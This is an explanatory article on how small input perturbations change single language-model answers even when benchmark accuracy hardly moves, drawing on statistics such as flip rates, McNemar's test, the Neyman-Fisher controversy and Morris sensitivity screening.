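# How small input changes affect language models case by case, and what average robustness scores hide

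## Cases, perturbations and the ways an output can change

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written input, the prompt. Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. To test robustness, researchers alter the prompts in ways that should make no difference, such as adding a typo, rewording a sentence or inserting irrelevant text, and measure accuracy again. Similar scores make the model look robust, but accuracy is an average, and it can stay nearly the same while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. People who depend on one particular answer, such as one about a patient or a customer's refund, may need more information than an average provides.

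In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of gibberish, random letter strings such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", in front of benchmark questions. One question asked which vowel in a list lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. Without the gibberish, OpenAI's gpt-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, answered Z, which is not a vowel. With the gibberish, it correctly answered E. Another question asked for 22 / 2 + 9. Without the gibberish, the model first gave the wrong option, 19, then worked the sum through to 20 and ended on the right option. With the gibberish, it also started with 19, but then wrote 11 + 9 = 19 in its working and did not correct the error. Both questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Over the 500 MMLU-Pro questions in the experiment, accuracy changed by only 2.1 percentage points.

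### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. Attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small, which is how gibberish at the front of a prompt can affect an answer at the end. From the vector at the last position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

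pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use a toy example of a customer-support program with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token for simplicity.

| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
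| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. The margin, which is the top token's score minus the runner-up's, is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15.

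The software then selects a token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, so this program would look up the order every time. Under sampling it makes a random draw, and at T = 1 about 36 percent of runs would begin with one of the other steps. The software adds the selected token to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the result, so a different token early on can change everything after it. In a chat this may only change the wording, but here one customer gets an order lookup and another, with the same message, gets an escalation.

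A temperature of zero usually means greedy decoding, since the sampling formula cannot divide by zero. Hosted services often return different answers to the same prompt at this setting, although greedy decoding should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on traffic, and changing it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of the model's scores.

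Rounding differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. Measurements across several chips, batch sizes and models in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) fit this explanation. Token probabilities hardly varied when they were close to 0 or 1, but varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. In reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, an early difference can affect more of the text that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in the first tokens can lead these models to different chains of thought and different accuracy. Users also can't always choose greedy decoding. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer offers sampling settings, according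 to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models.

A single run is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would answer a case correctly.

### What counts as a perturbation

A perturbation is a small change to the input that should not alter the right answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, sort perturbations by what they do to the prompt:

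- Word-level changes are typos, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts stray characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines, before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrase rewords the question.

Another kind of change is adding irrelevant context. Besides gibberish, Zhang and colleagues tried more natural text, such as random web pages and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark. An AI agent, a model that calls software tools and acts on the results, can also encounter small changes outside the user's prompt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes reordered data fields and changed date formats in its tests. The size of a change also matters, and *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*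 (2026) sets out five levels of severity for each kind, so that a test can add a little padding or a lot.

Researchers have to check that a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. Deleting "not" from the vowel question makes E incorrect, so a model should then change its answer. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 altered prompts for each pairing of a benchmark and a perturbation. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted short words, three human experts also labelled 35 samples per pairing. Overall, 99.8 percent of the judged prompts kept all the crucial information. GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and helped to judge them, which weakens the check, though people annotated paraphrases as well.

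Adversarial attacks differ from ordinary typos, even when the edits look alike, because an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) isolates the effect of that search by comparing token swaps chosen by HotFlip with random swaps at the same positions in the text. HotFlip uses the model's own gradients (how strongly its output responds to each part of the input) to pick harmful swaps. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

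*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness to attack as 1 minus the highest risk that any permitted attack can produce. Studies of ordinary perturbations usually average over many changes instead. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, prefer the average for their measure because it can be estimated by sampling and describes typical behaviour. The worst case and the average can differ greatly. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible one-letter typos and three of them reliably produce a wrong answer. A random typo then causes a wrong answer 0.3 percent of the time, while an attacker who can try them all succeeds every time. A good result against random typos is therefore no evidence of safety against that attacker, and a successful attack is little evidence of how typos affect ordinary users.

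### The basic quantities

A case is one input whose answer matters in itself: a benchmark question, a patient record, a task for an agent. The chance of a correct answer, s, is the probability that the model answers a given case correctly under given conditions. Take N cases and M perturbations. Write sᵢ₀ for the chance on case i with the original prompt, and sᵢⱼ for the chance on the same case with perturbation j. The per-case effect, in the notation of Zhang and colleagues, is

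Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

and the mean effect is the average of the per-case effects:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ

A per-case effect of −1 means an always-right case became always wrong, and +1 means the reverse. The mean effect equals the change in accuracy, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages.

Nobody can observe s directly, so researchers estimate it from repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each question at temperature 1, 20 times without gibberish and 20 times with it (twice with each of ten gibberish texts). If the model answered a question correctly in 14 of the runs without gibberish and 9 of the runs with it, the estimated per-case effect would be 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25. Estimates from 20 runs are rough. For a case with s = 0.5, the typical error in each share of correct answers is about 0.11. With a single run per prompt, as in Brittlebench, researchers cannot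 separate the effect of a perturbation from ordinary variation between runs, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge.

A flip is a change in one case's answer from right to wrong (a lost answer) or from wrong to right (a gained one). Flips can occur even when the per-case effect is zero. If s is 0.5 both with and without the perturbation, half of all pairs of runs will show a flip. The per-case effect is also an average over perturbations, so opposite effects can cancel. If five gibberish texts raise a case's s from 0.5 to 0.9 and five others lower it to 0.1, Δᵢ is zero even though each text changed s by 0.4.

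### Helping, amplifying and stabilising are different things

A perturbation helps a case if Δᵢ is positive and hurts it if Δᵢ is negative.

A small input difference can grow on its way to the output (amplification) or die out (damping). In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) shift the numbers that represent the prompt by a tiny amount, measure how far the model's final internal vector moves, and divide the second shift by the first. A ratio far above 1 means strong amplification. In two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the tiniest differences either grew rapidly in the early layers or vanished. The ratio does not measure correctness, and amplification can change a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Even a large internal shift may leave the answer unchanged if the top option leads by a wide margin. *How Perturbations Propagate*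 makes the related point that a small change in output can conceal a substantial shift inside the model.

Stabilising a case means making its answers more repeatable from run to run, and destabilising it means making them less repeatable. The usual measure is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, s(1−s), where s is the probability that the model is right. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when s is 0.5, and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Doubling it gives the probability that one of two runs on the same input is right and the other wrong. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues use a rescaled version, (2s−1)², which equals 1 − 4s(1−s) and ranges from 0 when s is 0.5 to 1 when the outcome is perfectly consistent.

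Four invented cases show that a perturbation can help or hurt in combination with either change in stability:

| Chance of a correct answer | Per-case effect | s(1−s) | Two runs disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 50% → 18% | Better, more stable |
| 0.5 → 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 50% → 18% | Worse, more stable |
| 0.95 → 0.6 | −0.35 | 0.0475 → 0.24 | 9.5% → 48% | Worse, less stable |
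| 0.05 → 0.4 | +0.35 | 0.0475 → 0.24 | 9.5% → 48% | Better, less stable |

The case that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 is a problem for anyone who treats consistency as a sign of quality. A careful user might ask the question five times and go with the majority. Before the perturbation, three or more of the five answers would be right half the time; afterwards, less than 1 percent of the time. Any two answers would also be more likely to be both right or both wrong, so the user would have less reason to suspect a problem. In the case that rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the answers become less consistent because the model gets more of them right.

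The measure records only whether an answer is right, so a model that gives a different wrong answer on every run has s = 0 and a variance of zero, and looks perfectly stable. This can easily happen on a question with ten options, and noticing it requires comparing the answers themselves.

The table has no column for amplification because it cannot be determined from the chances alone. If s jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 after a small edit, the difference made by the edit did not die out before reaching the output. But if s stays at 0.9, the difference may have faded in the early layers, or it may have grown greatly without changing the top answer. Only measurements inside the model can show which happened.

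The four per-case effects add up to zero, so accuracy over these cases is 50 percent both before and after the perturbation, even though each case changed by at least 35 percentage points. The mean of s(1−s) rises only from 0.149 to 0.165, so averaging also hides most of the change in stability.

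## Why a mean effect near zero says little about single cases

Suppose a researcher runs a model once on 1,000 questions, then once more with a typo in each question. The model gets 700 right without the typos. With them, it gets 60 of those 700 wrong and 55 of the other 300 right.

| | Right with typo | Wrong with typo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without typo | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong without typo | 55 | 245 | 300 |
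| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

With G answers gained, L lost and N cases in all,

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N

flip rate = (G + L) / N

With typos in the input, accuracy falls only from 70 to 69.5 percent, but 11.5 percent of the answers flip between right and wrong. The two accuracies alone don't show how many answers flipped, because many combinations of gains and losses produce the same pair. If the typos had made five right answers wrong across 1,000 questions and corrected none, the accuracies would be the same, but the flip rate would be 0.5 percent.

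People who debate robustness accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how much the flips matter and how many of the 115 would have occurred anyway if the researcher had run the original questions twice.

### How far two similar scores can disagree

The two accuracies do set limits on the flip rate. Call them a and b, written as shares, and call the flip rate f. The flips must at least account for the net change, so f cannot be smaller than |a − b|. For the upper limit, note that the model gets a flipped case right in one run and wrong in the other. Each flipped case therefore uses up one right answer, and the two runs together supply only a + b of those per question. It also uses up one wrong answer, and the supply of those is (1 − a) + (1 − b). So

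|a − b| ≤ f ≤ the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b

Two runs that both score 80 percent can differ on anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of the cases. They differ on 40 percent when no case is wrong in both runs.

| Accuracy of both runs | Largest possible flip rate | Flip rate if the two runs were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 2.0% |

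The last column, 2a(1 − a), assumes that getting a question right in one run is independent of getting it right in the other. Real runs usually disagree less than that, because a model tends to get the same easy questions right each time. The table also shows that very high accuracy limits how many answers can change. If a model scores 99 percent with and without a perturbation, few answers can have switched between right and wrong, whereas at about 50 percent both times, almost any number could have.

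*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent for four prompt wordings on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two runs with the lowest and highest of these scores could differ in correctness on as few as 1.4 percent of the questions or as many as 30.8 percent.

The same limits apply to the chance of a correct answer, s. For one case, the absolute difference between two chances s₀ and s₁ cannot exceed either s₀ + s₁ or 2 − s₀ − s₁. Averaging these limits over cases shows that the mean absolute change (the average size of the per-case effects, ignoring sign) obeys the same inequality as the flip rate.

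### What McNemar's test compares

A researcher who wants to know whether a drop of 0.5 points could be due to chance will often turn to McNemar's test. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for comparing two percentages that come from the same people or items. In its usual form the test computes

(L − G)² / (L + G)

If lost and gained answers are equally likely, this number exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. In the typo example it is 25/115, or 0.22, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time. The researcher would find no evidence of a difference, even though more than one answer in nine has changed.

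McNemar's test doesn't use the 885 unchanged answers, and the more answers flip, the larger the gap between lost and gained answers must be to reach significance. With 115 flips, the gap must be at least 23, for instance 69 lost and 46 gained, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. A change of six answers lost and none gained is significant at that level in the exact version of the test (p = 0.03). The test can therefore give a significant result when six answers change and an insignificant one when 115 do, because it measures whether more flips go in one direction than the other.

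With only one run per prompt, a count of flips can't separate the effect of typos from random variation between runs. Suppose the model answers 770 questions the same way every time and gets each of the other 230 right half the time (s = 0.5). Two runs would differ on about 115 questions even if the typos had no effect.

### Two hypotheses of no effect

Statisticians had quarrelled over a closely related matter in 1935, when Jerzy Neyman presented a paper on farm experiments to the Royal Statistical Society and Ronald Fisher attacked it in the discussion. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, reconstruct the dispute. The two men meant different things by "no effect". Neyman's null hypothesis is that the treatments give the same average yield over the whole field. Fisher's, now known as the sharp null, is that every single plot would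 yield the same under each treatment. For a language model, in the notation used earlier for the chance of a correct answer, the two hypotheses become:

- Neyman: the mean effect Δ is zero.
- Fisher: sᵢⱼ = sᵢ₀ for every case i and every perturbation j.

Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but the reverse does not hold, as a small example from Sabbaghi and Rubin shows.

| | Yield under treatment 1 | Yield under treatment 2 | Effect of switching |
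|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, plot 1 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Block 1, plot 2 | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Block 2, plot 1 | 20 | 3 | −17 |
| Block 2, plot 2 | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Average | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |

Neyman's hypothesis holds here exactly, and Fisher's fails on every plot.

Neyman preferred the average because he thought that in agriculture "it is immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to local soil, so long as their yields on a larger field are equal. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne, whom Sabbaghi and Rubin quote, later thought that the choice should depend on the purpose. In his view, basic researchers should want to discover that treatments act differently on different plots and to explain why, while Neyman's hypothesis suits technological experiments that answer a specific question about a particular batch of material. A company that cares only about the total number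 of support tickets its model resolves is much like Neyman's farmer, but for a patient who receives one answer, the effect on that answer matters.

Testing Fisher's sharp null instead of the mean effect helps less with single cases than one would hope. Rejecting the sharp null does not imply an effect that is predictably positive or negative (*Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect*, 2016), and failing to reject it is only weak evidence that it is true. In *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, Ding (2014) simulated an experiment on 100 units whose individual effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.56. Over 1,000 random assignments of 70 units to treatment and 30 to control, Fisher's test rejected the sharp null only 8 times, although it was false. The test compared the averages of the two groups, so effects of opposite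 sign could cancel.

When outcomes are simply right or wrong, choosing a different test statistic does not help detect effects that cancel. Ding proves that for such outcomes every test statistic is equivalent to the difference in averages in standard designs, and that for matched pairs Fisher's test becomes McNemar's test in large samples. With one run per prompt, even a test of the stronger hypothesis therefore just compares the number of answers lost with the number gained, so detecting effects that cancel takes more data on each case.

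### Many patterns with one average

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe drew four scatterplots with the same correlation and very different shapes. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) does the same for causal effects, with four graphs of individual effects, each with an average of 0.1. The table below pairs the patterns from that paper with invented language-model examples.

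| Pattern | Individual effects | A version with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 for everyone | s rises by 0.1 on every question |
| Low variation | Between 0 and 0.2 | s rises by 0.05 on 500 questions and by 0.15 on 500 |
| High variation | Some positive, some negative | s rises by 0.3 on 600 questions and falls by 0.2 on 400 |
| Occasional large effects | Zero for most, large for a few | 100 questions go from never right to always right, and 900 stay the same |

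In these graphs the variation has no visible cause. Gelman and colleagues also draw four graphs in which the effect depends on something that can be measured beforehand. As that measure increases, the effect may rise steadily, start only above a threshold, level off, or peak in the middle. A medical treatment can have a peak in the middle if the healthiest patients don't need it and it comes too late for the sickest.

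Their main example comes from a doctor who was planning a trial of a coronavirus drug and expected the drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. If survival rose from 30 to 55 percent, the drug might save 250 of every 1,000 patients and harm nobody. It might instead save 350 and kill 100, and the trial would show the same benefit. The limits derived for accuracy also apply here, so the same survival rates could come from a drug that saves 550 patients and kills 300.

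Gelman and colleagues also conclude that an average effect is not a fixed property of a treatment, because it depends on who is in the study. A perturbation's mean effect on a benchmark likewise depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a perturbation lowers s by 0.2 on arithmetic questions and raises it by 0.2 on history questions. The mean effect is zero on a benchmark with equal numbers of both, but −0.12 for an accountant whose questions are 80 percent arithmetic and 20 percent history. A mean effect near zero on a benchmark therefore may not predict even the mean effect for another group of users.

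### Running the same case under both conditions

Medical researchers concentrate on averages partly because they have little choice. A patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect by comparing two similar groups, but it cannot determine how much the effect varies between patients. The variance of the individual effects appears in the formula for the trial's precision, and Ding notes that the observed data cannot identify it, so statisticians can only put bounds on it.

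Giving the same patient both treatments in turn does not fully solve the problem either. The first treatment may have lasting effects, and Gelman and colleagues warn that treatment order can influence the result.

A language model does not have this limitation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a model can produce any number of independent answers to one question, whereas people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and medical treatments "cannot be undone". A run in a fresh session retains nothing from the previous run. A researcher can therefore estimate both chances of a correct answer for the same case, as Zhang and colleagues did with 20 runs for each. This makes it possible to measure the per-case effect, which cannot be measured in medicine, with an error that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

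The model has to stay the same throughout, which researchers can't always control. Kishore (2026) cautions in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that companies update proprietary models without notice. Cost is another limit. One run of 1,000 questions under each of two conditions takes 2,000 calls to the model, and 20 runs take 40,000.

### Sensitivity as an interaction

Analysis of variance, a method that Fisher developed, gives case-level sensitivity a precise place. It splits the chance of a correct answer on case i under condition j into four parts:

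sᵢⱼ = μ + cᵢ + pⱼ + (cp)ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, cᵢ is how much easier or harder case i is than average, and pⱼ is how much condition j raises or lowers all cases alike. The remainder, (cp)ᵢⱼ, is the case-by-perturbation interaction. If it is zero throughout, every per-case effect equals the mean effect. The more the per-case effects differ from the mean effect, the larger the interaction.

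The four invented cases from the earlier table of chances have an overall average of 0.5 both with and without the perturbation, so pⱼ is zero.

| s without | s with | Average for the case | Interaction with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.700 | +0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.300 | −0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | −0.175 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 | +0.175 |

Differences between the cases account for 62 percent of the variance among the eight chances. The other 38 percent comes from the interaction, which is the variation in the perturbation's effect from case to case. The perturbation's average effect accounts for none of the variance, so a researcher who tested only that effect would conclude that the perturbation did nothing.

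Kishore applies the same decomposition to language models as graders. In the simulated data, 120 students each write a request to a professor, and three models grade every request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Some wordings produce higher grades overall, which changes the average. The interaction between request and wording measures how much changing the wording reorders the students. The two effects account for almost equal shares of the variance, at 3.3 and 3.2 percent.

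Kishore's example also shows why a repeatable answer can still be sensitive to the choice of wording or model. An interaction with a particular prompt recurs on every run of that prompt, so reruns alone cannot reveal it. Repeated runs of a single model and wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but reliability was only 0.74 when Kishore counted differences between equally acceptable wordings and models as error.

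Researchers need repeated runs as well as several prompts to isolate the interaction between question and prompt. Brittlebench has only one run per prompt, so Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Their model also nests the perturbations within the questions, so shifts that affect all questions and shifts that affect only some fall into the same component. Messing's model has separate terms for the prompt, the interaction, and the noise between repeated runs.

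### Why averaging shrinks the interaction

Messing's formula for the uncertainty of a benchmark score explains how large per-case effects can leave so little trace in it. With N questions and V prompt wordings, the two relevant terms are

(variance of the prompt effect) / V + (variance of the interaction) / (N × V)

Adding questions leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the second. Suppose a typo raises or lowers s by 0.3 on each question, with the direction set by an independent coin toss. Over 1,000 questions, the mean effect would typically be about 0.3/√1,000, or 0.01, in size. Accuracy would change by about one percentage point even though s changed by 30 points on every question. Large effects in unrelated directions can be expected to average out to nearly zero, so a mean effect near zero is poor evidence that the individual effects are small. If a perturbation hurts most cases,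 the losses do not cancel and accuracy falls.

Messing observed this kind of shrinkage in AILuminate, a benchmark in which models judge whether other models' responses are safe. Run-to-run noise and the leftover higher-order interactions were large for single items, yet each contributed less than 0.5 percent to the variance of the overall score. The responses came from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1, but the division by N works the same way for any model, including the stronger ones released since. The same division applies to MMLU, where Messing found that all the prompt terms together made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the score. This figure measures how much wording affects the benchmark average, and wording could still have large effects on single questions.

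Estimating an interaction also takes a much larger sample than estimating a main effect. Gelman and colleagues put it at 16 times as large under some reasonable assumptions.

### Morris's method and the absolute value

Engineers ran into the same cancellation in computer simulations. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, wanted to find out which of a simulation's many inputs affect its output. The method changes one input by a fixed step δ, leaves the others alone, and divides the change in the output by the step:

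elementary effect = [y(x with one input raised by δ) − y(x)] / δ

The user repeats this from different random starting points, because an input may matter in some circumstances but not others. For each input, Morris takes the mean of the elementary effects, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. With k inputs and r repetitions, the procedure needs r(k + 1) runs of the simulation.

In an invented crop model, extra water helps on dry soil and does harm on wet soil. Four starting points might give elementary effects of +3, +1, −1 and −3. Their mean, μ, is zero, so ranking the inputs by μ would put water at the bottom. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) points out that μ can miss an influential input when its effects have different signs. A large standard deviation, σ, would give a warning, but comparing two numbers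 for every input is inefficient in a model with many inputs and outputs. The paper therefore proposes μ*, the mean of the absolute values, which is 2 here.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effects, so Campolongo and colleagues recommend looking at μ as well, which needs no extra runs. If μ and μ* are both high, the input always pushes the output the same way; if μ is low and μ* is high, the direction depends on the circumstances. Campolongo and colleagues used the method on a chemical model of dimethylsulphide, a gas that plays a part in climate change. μ* has since come into general use, and the guide to Morris's method in mogp-emulator's *Procedure* lists it alongside μ and σ.

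The method can be applied to language models if the perturbation replaces the input and the cases replace the starting points. The mean effect then corresponds to μ and the mean absolute change to μ*. For the four invented cases, the mean effect is 0 and the mean absolute change is 0.375. With only a few runs per case, noise raises the estimate of the mean absolute change, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling.

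The mean absolute change is still an average, so it does not show how the effects are distributed. In the table based on the causal quartets, it is 0.26 for the high-variation pattern and 0.1 for each of the others. A small improvement on all 1,000 questions can give the same value as a complete reversal on 100 of them.

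## The view that averages are the right summary and that models are mostly robust

For many purposes, the average is the number people need. Suppose a company's model handles 100,000 support requests a month, with an average chance of success of 0.70. It will resolve about 70,000 of them. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of that total is at most 145, however much the chances vary between requests. If customers' typos make some requests harder and others easier but leave the average at 0.70, the model will still resolve about 70,000. The company has no reason to care which ones, as long as every request is worth the same.

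The argument also applies to individual users, up to a point. If a user can't tell whether a typo will help or hurt on their question, the average is their best estimate of their chances. Knowing that effects are large in individual cases won't help them unless they can also find out the direction of the effect in their own case. Benchmarks compare models over a population of questions, and a buyer who has to choose one model for all of them will usually want the one with the higher average.

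Defenders of averages can also argue on empirical grounds that models are more robust than their reputation suggests, because bad scoring caused much of the reported sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for this.

### Large swings in the early studies

Language models' reputation for being sensitive to small prompt changes dates from 2023 and 2024. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. These were extreme cases, and the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points across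 LLaMA-2 and Falcon models.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models for *State of What Art?* (2024). One task was to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's score from 54 to 12 percent and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's from 19 to 81 percent. A model could also rank first with one wording and last with another that meant the same thing.

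These researchers mostly proposed better averages. In a 2023 post that Sclar and colleagues cite, Armen Aghajanyan reported that an internal model gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU when the options were labelled "(A)" instead of "A". Aghajanyan concluded that evaluation "requires marginalizing across all prompts that describe the task", which means averaging over them. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three scores for three uses. Developers of a new model should report its average accuracy over many paraphrases (AvgP). Someone who builds a product around one fixed prompt should look at the accuracy with the best paraphrase (MaxP). For a platform with many uses, they combine the two:

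combined score = MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)]

A model with a best score of 0.90 and an average of 0.70 gets a combined score of 0.72. A steadier model with a best score of 0.85 and an average of 0.80 gets 0.81 and ranks higher. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting the range across formats, but accepted that a single format may be enough for many uses. All of these measures are calculated from accuracy over a whole set of questions, so none of them shows whether a particular answer changed.

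### How scoring can create sensitivity

Software that marks multiple-choice tests often uses log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. It computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This works well if the model would start its reply with the option's letter. But one of the templates in Hua and colleagues asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so every letter has a low probability as the next token, and the most probable letter may not be the one the model would have written a few words later.

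Software that compares the model's text with a stored answer can go wrong in other ways. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently from the stored one. Word-overlap scoring gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the stored answer is "50 years".

The early studies used methods of this kind. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for the tasks they took from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked the options by probability, but also tried matching the start of the model's output against the right answer. A single formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24 percent of cases with matching, and in 11 percent with ranking. With matching, accuracy also correlated strongly with how often the output contained any valid option (0.64 to 0.96, depending on the model). Some formats evidently lowered the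 score because the model stopped giving answers that the software could recognise.

Whether this counts as an artefact depends on how the reply is used. A person would understand it, but a program that needs a letter from A to D could not process it.

### The experiment by Hua and colleagues

Hua and colleagues tested four small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels or the requested form of the answer, and the models answered with greedy decoding.

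The researchers then compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

The largest difference they report is for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the near-chance score on the worst template was mainly due to the scoring method.

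Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows the averages for the multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring, four open-weight models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
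| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two middle columns give the fair comparison. The last column is higher partly because the commercial models are well ahead of the small ones, and changing the template can't easily reverse a large lead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four small models depended considerably on the template, even with the judge.

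Two further results support the scoring explanation. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic method already recognised equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. The judge also made older models look steadier. The standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the family in which Sclar and colleagues had found some of their largest swings. If only newer models were robust, better scoring should not have reduced the measured variation in an old one this much.

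However, the comparison on multiple-choice questions changed both what the model produced and how it was graded. With log-likelihood scoring the model wrote nothing, while the judge graded a written reply, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of letting the model write from the benefit of more flexible grading. The judge can also add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 when it judged itself and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did. For most of the other models, the two judges gave very similar results.

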